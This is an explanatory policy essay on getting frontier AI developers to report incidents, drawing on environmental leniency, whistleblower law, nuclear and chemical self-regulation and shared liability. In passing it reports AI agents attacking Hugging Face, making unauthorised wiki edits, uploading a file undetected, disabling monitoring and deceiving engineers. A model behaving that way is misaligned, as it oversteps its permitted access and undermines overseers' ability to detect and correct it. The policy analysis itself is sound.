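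A duty to report near misses also has to be clear. Kesari found that when state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. When federal rules on vehicle defects were vague, car makers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had denied.

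The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the state AI laws leaves similar room for argument. A list of observable events would leave less. It could include an agent gaining access to a computer outside its test environment, disabling monitoring, or changing another organisation's website without permission. The list would cover both the attack on Hugging Face and the edits to the German wiki, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of 50 deaths.

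The main drawback of a wider trigger is the number of reports. If each of the 15,000 wiki edits required its own form, the important facts could get lost. An authority could accept one report for a series of related events, and let developers send a short notice first and the details later. Even with a wider trigger, developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

### Leniency for polluters that confess

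Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it and fix it. The EPA reduces or waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but it can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rules. It also loosely assures the company that it won't recommend criminal prosecution.

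For full leniency, a company must generally:

- report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before a regulator would probably have found it
- correct it within 60 days in most cases, and take steps to prevent another
- not have committed a similar violation in the past several years
- cooperate with the agency.

The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have put public health in imminent danger. It also excludes violations the company found through monitoring that the law already required.

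Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, Toffel and Short matched 688 disclosers with facilities that had not disclosed, for a total of 19,986 facilities. Each match was in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. Toffel and Short then compared how the two groups changed over the next five years.

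They counted government inspections and abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as a spill from a ruptured tank. A facility had a clean record if the authorities had cited no violations and taken no enforcement action against it in the year of disclosure or the two years before.

| Facilities that disclosed | Abnormal releases, relative to similar non-disclosers | Inspections, relative to similar non-disclosers |
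|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Recent violations | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Among facilities that disclosed violations, those with clean records improved and regulators inspected them less, but neither was true of those with recent violations. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), similarly found that, overall, disclosing facilities improved and regulators shifted their attention to other companies.

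The study can't prove that disclosing caused the improvement. A new manager who took safety seriously might have both disclosed old violations and repaired the tanks. Before the disclosures, releases at these facilities had followed much the same trend as at the others, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The facilities also reported their own releases, so some of the fall could reflect poorer reporting.

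### Who takes the offer

Researchers disagree about whether inspections make companies more likely to disclose violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), an earlier study of the Audit Policy, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently paid them more attention. This fits the theory that companies find leniency attractive only when staying silent is risky.

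*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no such effect. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used it but had been caught violating environmental laws. This comparison could understate the effect of inspections because the second group included only companies that had been caught.

The same study found that large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy. They mostly disclosed reporting violations, such as failing to file required information, rather than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. AI developers are large, so they might readily use a similar policy, but they could mostly disclose missed paperwork and seldom report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its engineers.

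Some regulators distrust companies that report their own violations. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that had disclosed a violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A promise of leniency means less to a developer that can't predict which inspector it will get.

### Do safe harbours excuse negligence?

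A safe harbour goes further than a discretionary reduction because it guarantees a company protection from specified penalties or lawsuits if the company meets its conditions. Critics can object that this lets a careless company escape punishment by filling in a form.

Waiving fines for reported incidents weakens a developer's incentive to prevent them if the waiver is unconditional. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%. If each incident brings a $30 million fine, the precaution saves an average of $3 million a year, so the developer pays for it. If reporting the incident cancels the whole fine, the precaution saves nothing and the developer drops it, unless an incident would hurt its own business. But if the developer must also carry out a $25 million repair after each incident, the precaution saves an average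 of $2.5 million a year, so it is worth paying for even without a fine.

The EPA's conditions suggest how a safe harbour for AI could preserve this incentive, but some would be hard to check.

| Condition | Why it preserves deterrence | Difficulty of checking it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | A developer can't wait to see whether anyone notices | The filing date is easy to check, but the date of discovery requires internal records |
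| Completeness | A developer that hides the worst facts loses its protection | Hard without access to records and staff |
| Repair | Carelessness still costs money | Hard, because a retrained model may behave well in tests and fail later |
| No repetition | A developer can't buy repeated forgiveness with repeated reports | Hard when two incidents have the same cause but look different |
| No serious harm | The worst cases remain punishable | Easy if someone has died, much harder for a near miss |

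Prompt reports are also less complete, because a developer that reports within days will not yet know everything. A safe harbour could protect the first notice provisionally and keep that protection in place only if the final report is honest. Cruise would have lost the protection for omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian, since its staff had the video.

The EPA gives firms no leniency for violations they discover through compulsory monitoring. Applying the same rule to AI would be a mistake, because if the law required developers to monitor their models, they would get no leniency for most of what they found.

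A safe harbour from California's reporting fines would give developers little extra reason to report, since they can already avoid the fines by reporting promptly. They have more to fear from lawsuits that use their reports as evidence. A narrow safe harbour could keep the report itself out of court but let victims and prosecutors use any other evidence. OpenAI would still have been accountable for the attack on Hugging Face, which became public without OpenAI's help. A safe harbour that blocked victims' lawsuits altogether would encourage more reports, but victims would lose the chance to win compensation in court.

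### Confidential reports

Confidentiality protects a developer from rivals and bad publicity. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report for a lawsuit. This is weak evidence about how companies would behave, because the physicians were individuals describing what they might do.

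Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people it threatens. American manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. California keeps AI incident reports confidential, apart from a yearly summary. It could publish the number of reports and the types of failure sooner, but there are so few developers that even those facts might reveal who had filed.

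### Records that a developer can't discard

A company that expects a lawsuit may keep fewer records, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Missing records are a more serious problem than a vague report, because an investigator can't recover evidence that never existed. A duty to preserve records makes incidents harder to conceal and easier to discover later.

For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what such records should contain for AI agents. An agent works through many steps, so its final answer may reveal little about how an incident began. Their suggestions include the messages the agent exchanged, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and which tasks it passed to other agents. They focused mainly on attacks on agents, but suggest that similar descriptions could help when an agent causes the harm.

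The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short to trace an attack that builds up gradually. OpenAI apparently took about seven months, longer than that minimum, to discover the file that one of its models uploaded in October 2025. The rule applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the requirements for those systems until at least December 2027. A rule for frontier developers would need a longer period and would have to cover internal tests.

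Keeping every record is also risky because the records may contain customers' personal data or trade secrets. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that attackers could target the reporting system. An authority could reduce this risk by leaving most records with the developer and inspecting them when needed, but it would still have to ensure that nobody had altered them.

### Employees who speak up

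Records are of little use if no outsider knows to ask for them. Whistleblowers can alert outsiders, and a large company has many potential whistleblowers. If 100 employees know about an incident and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

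California's SB 53 protects any employee from retaliation for telling the authorities that they reasonably believe a developer has broken the law, for example by not reporting a critical safety incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this a major improvement. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, tell the employee each month what they have done in response, and inform the board every quarter.

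SB 53 gives whistleblowers much weaker protection when the danger they report involves no violation of the law. It then covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger arises from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An engineer who tells the state about a near miss that the company lawfully kept to itself may therefore have no protection under SB 53. Requiring companies to report more near misses would also protect more whistleblowers, because withholding those reports would then be illegal.

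Outside evaluation companies are not covered, and neither are contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a group of experts prepared at the governor's request, had recommended both whistleblower protection and safe harbours for outside evaluators. It argued that these could reveal more than developers' own disclosures.

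A company that retaliates against a whistleblower faces a state penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.002% of a year's revenue. LawAI points out that the employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. The law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which helps the employee, but they still have to sue a much richer company.

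Rewards might persuade employees to report when protection alone doesn't. California could pay whistleblowers a share of the fine, but 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, and a senior AI engineer could lose more than that in pay and stock by leaving. Larger rewards would be more tempting, but they could also encourage employees to skip the internal channel or to wait until a small violation grows enough to earn a larger reward.

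### Refundable bonds

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a think tank's summary of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. Kolt and his co-authors also propose anonymising reports to protect reputations and, if reporting becomes compulsory, introducing safe harbours and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

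A bond avoids the problem of low statutory fines because developers can agree on any amount. Suppose a developer deposits $50 million and gets back $10 million a year. Reporting an incident would cost it $20 million, and if it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the scheme's organisers would find out and keep the remaining deposit. In the first year, the expected loss from silence is $15 million, which is not quite enough to make the developer report. The deposit would have to be above about $67 million. By the fifth year, only $10 million remains, and the expected loss falls to $3 million.

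The organisers could solve this by holding the full deposit until a developer leaves. But at a 10% financing rate, tying up $67 million would cost $6.7 million a year, which OpenAI could easily afford and a start-up might not. The developers would also have to trust someone to decide what counted as good faith. The organisers would have to keep some deposits for the bond to deter anyone, but nobody would join if they did so too readily.

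### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief combines several of these measures. The table lists the brief's recommendations alongside the four causes of underreporting: firms don't detect incidents, the law is narrow, firms interpret the law narrowly, or firms conceal incidents.

| GovAI's recommendation | Causes it could reduce | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Narrow law | Developers with poor monitoring still report less |
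| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Narrow law, narrow reading | Outsiders rarely witness these incidents |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Narrow reading, concealment | Someone must learn of the incident first |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | No detection, concealment | Doesn't help if the agent stays on the developer's computers |
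| Specify which data developers must keep | No detection, concealment | Someone has to search the data |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Narrow reading, concealment | Little appeal if silence is safe |
| Require repair plans, check them and share lessons | No detection at other developers | Makes reporting more expensive |

The recommendations are most useful for fixing laws that cover too little. Reporting rules that included near misses and incidents during evaluation would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office said fell below its threshold. Independent investigators could also have asked the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR and Redwood's inquiry. The EU's rules covered more, but they don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

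Better tracing of agents would help developers find out what their models had done. If the agents' pages on the German wiki had named OpenAI as the developer, the moderator who deleted them could have complained to the company at once, months before outside researchers published their findings.

None of GovAI's seven recommendations directly requires developers to monitor their models. The monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to adopt in August would fill part of this gap, though it would be most useful if it covered internal deception as well as attacks on other organisations. The list also leaves out whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information about an incident that never leaves the company.

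Requiring developers to repair failures could discourage them from reporting if the authority has no other reliable way to find those failures. If a repair costs $10 million, a developer that reports pays the full amount, while one that stays silent and has a 30% chance of discovery expects to pay $3 million. A safe harbour would have to be worth at least $7 million to make up the difference, so protection from California's $1 million fine would not be enough. The state could make silence more expensive or help pay for repairs by developers that report.

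## Can firms be made to police one another?

Engineers at a rival company may understand a frontier model better than any government inspector does. They may also have reason to care whether it is safe, because a disaster at one developer could bring lawsuits, stricter laws and public distrust on all the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers the consequences.

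American chemical companies lost public favour as a group in the 1980s. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the American chemical industry's favourable rating fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

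But a shared reputation may be a weak motive for a developer that hopes to reach the market first. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of its new model causing a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The disaster would do $500 billion of damage, but the developer could pay only $100 billion before it went bankrupt. The extra month would therefore save the developer $100 million on average. If the delay would cost it a lead worth $300 million, it releases the model now.

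Elm has four rivals, and each would lose $20 billion in business if Elm caused a disaster. An extra month of testing is worth $20 million to each of them. Even with their gains added to Elm's, the total would be only $180 million, which is still less than the month would cost.

Developers have cited competition to explain their own choices. According to Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes Elon Musk as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they would arrive with or without him.

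### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the utilities' support for INPO to a recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the industry's transformation *Hostages of Each Other*.

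The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to copy some of INPO's methods, and its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) gives the most detailed description of them. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors worked for INPO permanently, another third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only.

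The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president privately showed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities at a meeting. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The meetings seem to have kept executives' attention. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

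A bad grade also cost money, because the utilities' mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged well-run sites less. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

INPO kept the grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety failures at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but peer pressure failed for years before INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. When the company proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

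INPO also writes reports on events at individual plants so that other plants can avoid similar ones, as one of its executives explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The state laws on frontier AI do not require anyone to write such reports for developers.

The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have made nuclear plants safer. Emergency shutdowns, for example, had become much rarer. But every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and stricter federal regulation after Three Mile Island could explain part of the improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that the industry pays for INPO's work and that INPO did not inspect some plants sceptically enough. Private inspections can also lead a public regulator to do fewer of its own. The GAO,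 which audits the federal government, looked into a congressional concern that the NRC might be substituting INPO's evaluations for its own.

### The chemical industry's voluntary codes

In October 1989, American chemical companies responded to their falling reputation with a programme called Responsible Care. Their trade association made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

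King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, in which American plants report their emissions to the EPA, to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members of the program.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. For each year, they predicted every plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and they counted a plant as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved on this measure.

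Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's permanent characteristics, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because this comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped its members improve, but weaker reason to think it made them worse.

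The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could have mistakenly concluded that the programme was working. But after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have turned public attention towards companies that stayed out. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

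The oil spill commission judged Responsible Care more favourably, crediting its success to peer pressure at industry meetings. Executives may well have pressed lagging firms to improve, but the commission did not compare members' pollution with non-members'. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) made that comparison in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, and their findings were less favourable to the programme than King and Lenox's. Before the programme required outside certification, membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

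From 2005, members needed third-party certification. Two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 found no clear benefit from this requirement, though it should have made it harder for firms to join for the reputation and do nothing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither study rules out a small improvement, but they offer little support for King's claim, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), that his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise.

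### Which industry does AI resemble?

King and Lenox think INPO did better because it had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power, so their chief executives could easily meet. But the companies compete much harder than utilities did, and an engineer who inspected a rival's training methods could use what they learned at their own company. Michael Bromwich, the official in charge of offshore drilling, similarly told the oil spill commission that oil companies might resist inspections that exposed proprietary technology.

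The federal government has shown that it can act against an AI developer, but not predictably. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations, according to Lawfare. Inspectors from rival companies would have much more influence if a regulator had an established power to stop a release.

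### Making rivals share the damages

Friedman's proposal would give developers a larger financial stake in each other's safety. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other developers would have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer was.

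In the earlier example, Elm's disaster leaves $400 billion unpaid. If the four rivals split that equally, each owes $100 billion. An extra month of testing at Elm then saves each rival an average of $100 million, on top of the $20 million in business it protects.

| | Elm's gain from the extra month | Each rival's gain | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $100 million | $20 million | $180 million |
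| Shared residual liability | $100 million | $120 million | $580 million |

The total now exceeds the $300 million cost of the delay. Elm's own gain hasn't changed, because it still can't lose more than it has. It will therefore test for longer only if its rivals persuade it. They could each offer $50 million, for example, or refuse to share safety tools until Elm agrees. But each rival would prefer the other three to do the persuading, just as each member of the five-developer testing pool preferred the others to contribute.

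The scheme also can't collect more money than the industry has. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers that could each pay $100 billion would together cover about 3% of that.

Friedman acknowledges that his proposal depends on courts holding the first developer liable. If they did so only half the time, each rival's average gain from liability would be $50 million instead of $100 million. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that tort law is inadequate for frontier AI, that it makes matters worse in some respects, and that regulation is needed before harm occurs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, which would weaken liability further. If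 a state adopted both Ball's plan and Friedman's, rivals would have less to fear from each other's mistakes.

A developer might also take more risks if others had to pay for the damage. Friedman replies that the public already bears whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay, and that his scheme would move this cost to companies that can help prevent the damage. He would normally make rivals pay only after the developer at fault had run out of money. The developer would then lose as much as it would under ordinary law and have no new reason to be careless. He is less sure about letting a developer fail if it is close to a major safety breakthrough. Rescuing it before it runs out of money would again encourage risk-taking, so he suggests treating the rescue as a loan.

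### A self-regulatory body under government supervision

The other proposal copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities brokers. Its members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan along these lines that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

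The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how an industry body might police AI developers. Accredited evaluators would test models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit developers' risk management. The body could order a developer to fix a problem or recommend that a model lose its certificate. A federal agency would review the most important standards and have the final word on any decision that could block a release.

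Member fees would let the body pay its experts more than a government can. INPO set its salaries to match the industry's and spent $99 million in 2010, just under $1 million per reactor. Developers would also be paying the body rather than an examiner they had picked, which avoids the main problem with developer-paid testers.

The Frontier Model Forum already includes most of the leading developers, but another Lawfare article points out that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. It may also be the wrong body to build on. The oil spill commission insisted that any safety institute for oil companies stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because that group lobbied for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules. The Forum has argued for keeping compulsory incident reports narrow, so the same objection would apply to it, though less strongly.

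The SEC supervised large investment banks too lightly under a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, that let them assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. A body with compulsory membership and its own inspectors would be stricter, provided the government used its power to overrule the body's decisions.

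### Collusion and antitrust

Both proposals would have competitors discuss how much testing each model needs, which comes close to discussing when to release it. If each of Elm's rivals would win $50 million in sales while Elm spent another month on tests, they would want the delay even if the tests did nothing for safety. The five companies could also agree to slow down together and charge customers more for older models.

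American antitrust law restricts agreements of this kind and limits what an industry can do to its own members. King and Lenox cite these limits as one reason the chemical association had so little power to punish. Friedman thinks developers who genuinely cooperate on safety would probably win in court, where judges would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. He would still write an antitrust exemption into the law to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would make collusion easier, so a safer one would cover test methods and incident data but not prices or release dates.

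Government supervision offers more protection, because an agency could reject a rule that served only the members. Much would also depend on who sat on the board. Mark would give every member company a seat and add independent directors approved by the supervising agency. With six developers on the board, it would take seven independents to outvote them. Mark accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying and that a formal process would at least give outsiders a role.

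### Newcomers and careful developers

Shared liability could frighten investors away from small developers. A start-up with a 1% share of Elm's unpaid damages would owe $4 billion, which would bankrupt most start-ups. Friedman answers that shares would rise with computing power and revenue, so small companies would owe less. He also suggests that developers could insure each other and offer better cover to those that met higher safety standards. Established developers would then set the conditions for insuring newcomers, and they might choose standards that only they could meet.

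A self-regulatory body with compulsory membership can't keep a qualified company out, but its fees and tests could still be too expensive for a small one. Cato says the rules need not apply to every model. The body would have to set a threshold for which models are covered and decide how to divide its costs, which would raise the same disputes as any cost-sharing rule.

Careful developers have a stronger complaint about shared liability than about self-regulation. Under a self-regulatory body, they would pay for inspectors who mostly investigated other companies, but the offender would bear the penalties. Under shared liability, a developer that had run every test could owe $100 billion because Elm had not. Friedman replies that a safer developer would owe less, but he suggests measuring risk by computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, none of which a developer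 can reduce by testing more thoroughly.

The nuclear insurer had a better measure because it could see INPO's grades. A supervised self-regulatory body could grade AI developers similarly, and a law could use those grades to set each company's share of the damages. But a grade would then be worth billions of dollars, so developers would have far more reason to fight over it than utilities, whose grades mainly affected their insurance premiums and their chief executives' pride.

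## Where does the comparison with individuals fail?

Pride is a personal motive, and much of the best evidence on free-riding and rule-breaking comes from studies of students in laboratory games, taxpayers, truck drivers and athletes. Researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to different rules and watch them face the same choice. They can't do that with a handful of AI developers, so it matters which findings about people also apply to companies.

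### What works on individuals

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000), Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish free-riders. The 112 students played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid every member 0.4 tokens, the same rate of return as in the earlier example of five developers sharing tests, so each player again earned most by contributing nothing.

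Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had contributed, but not who they were, and could pay to reduce another player's income. The first punishment point against a player cost one token and took away 10% of that player's income for the round, and further points cost more.

If three players contributed everything and the fourth nothing, the free-rider would earn 44 tokens, compared with 32 if all four contributed everything. One punishment point from each of the other three would cut the free-rider's earnings to 30.8, so free-riding would no longer pay. But a player who cared only about money would never buy the point, particularly in a group that was about to break up. Many players bought points anyway, and the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more the others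 punished that player.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment possible | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, 53% of the same people contributed nothing.

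Taxpayers respond to what the authorities can check. In a study by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. People hid very little of the income that employers or banks had also reported to the authorities. Most of the evasion involved income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Officials later sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit, which increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

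Random drug testing relies on surprise. Since 2020, the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration has required trucking companies to carry out enough random tests each year to cover 50% of their driver positions for drugs and 10% for alcohol. Every driver has the same chance of selection in each draw, including drivers who have just been tested. If a company holds four equal draws a year, a driver has about a 41% chance of at least one drug test. Drivers who work for themselves must join a shared pool with at least one other driver, because a driver alone in a pool would know they were going to be selected.

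Elite athletes in the World Anti-Doping Agency's system must name a place where testers can find them for one hour each day. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a doping violation, even if the athlete has never failed a test.

### Groups may be less willing to punish

Companies make decisions through groups of people, and groups tend to be more calculating than individuals. Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed the experimental evidence in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* and concluded that groups follow the predictions of standard game theory more closely than individuals do. In Fehr and Gächter's game, standard theory predicts that nobody contributes and nobody pays to punish.

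Charness and Sutter's *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list that accompanies the article, describes several of the experiments. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other side rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rejection is therefore a costly way to punish greed. Groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did. They also seemed to accept smaller offers, though the experiment had too few cases to be sure. In another experiment, three-person groups gave almost 40% less than individuals did to a stranger who had no say in the split.

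Responsibility for others can also discourage cooperation. In a "stag hunt", two sides do best if both choose the cooperative option, but either can choose a smaller, safe reward that does not depend on what the other does. About a third of participants behaved differently when deciding on someone else's behalf, and nearly 90% of those chose the safer option. An executive who answers to shareholders might similarly keep the company out of a testing pool that would benefit everyone if all the others joined.

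Other experiments found no difference between groups and individuals, or found that any difference depended on how group members talked to each other. The groups were also small and decided quickly in a laboratory, whereas firms consist of "interacting and overlapping groups", according to the article's opening, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012). The evidence still gives reason to doubt that developers would spend money to punish a free-rider out of indignation. They would also struggle to see what each rival had contributed, which Fehr and Gächter's players could read on a screen.

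This weakens any testing pool that relies on its members to punish each other. An independent operator could instead check contributions and impose a penalty that the members had agreed on in advance. For the five developers in the earlier example, that penalty would have to exceed $6 million, or $12 million if the operator caught only half of the failures to contribute.

### What staff know and managers don't

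A driver who has taken drugs knows it, but no one person at a company knows everything its employees know. If news of an incident has to pass through four people to reach the manager who files reports, and each passes it on 90% of the time, the manager never hears of about a third of incidents, even though nobody has decided to hide anything.

Leniency for companies that confess can't recover these lost reports. A better rule would require one executive to ask every research team about incidents at regular intervals and record the answers. Employees could also file reports themselves, as American pilots do.

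A company can learn more by monitoring its staff and models, but penalties can discourage it from doing so. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing no matter how hard it tried to prevent it. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing but also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest. Arlen and Kraakman call the resulting incentive not to monitor a "perverse effect".

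In the invented figures below, each incident does $6 million of harm, and monitoring costs the company $1 million a year. Monitoring prevents four of ten incidents but makes each of the remaining six three times as likely to be discovered.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 10 | 6 |
| Chance that the authority discovers each one | 10% | 30% |
| Total harm | $60 million | $36 million |
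| Expected fines at $60 million per discovered incident | $60 million | $108 million |
| Expected fines if companies that monitor pay $20 million instead | $60 million | $36 million |

If the fine were $60 million whether or not a company monitored, monitoring would make the public safer but leave the company $49 million worse off. With the lower fine for companies that monitor, it would gain $23 million by monitoring.

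The lower fine follows Arlen and Kraakman's formula, which divides the harm by the probability of discovery ($6 million divided by 30%). They favour this kind of "composite" system, which sets high penalties but reduces them for companies that monitor for wrongdoing, investigate it and report it. These companies still pay a substantial amount, so they have a reason to prevent incidents and take the harm into account. A state with a $1 million maximum fine has little room to offer such a discount.

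The discount also works only if someone can tell good monitoring from bad. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies lack the information to do this, and that companies therefore set up largely cosmetic compliance programmes that reduce their liability but not their misconduct. For example, a developer could easily buy monitoring software and ignore its alerts.

Inspectors could address this objection by testing how well the monitoring works. They might stage ten harmless incidents, such as an agent trying to switch off a dummy alarm, and count how many the developer notices. A developer that noticed only two would not earn the discount, even if its written procedures were impressive.

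### Penalties that miss the decision-maker

A driver who fails a drug test loses the right to drive, whereas a company's shareholders bear most of the cost when it pays a fine. Arlen and Kraakman note that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of policing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability for it. An executive may also have retired or changed jobs by the time anyone discovers the wrongdoing.

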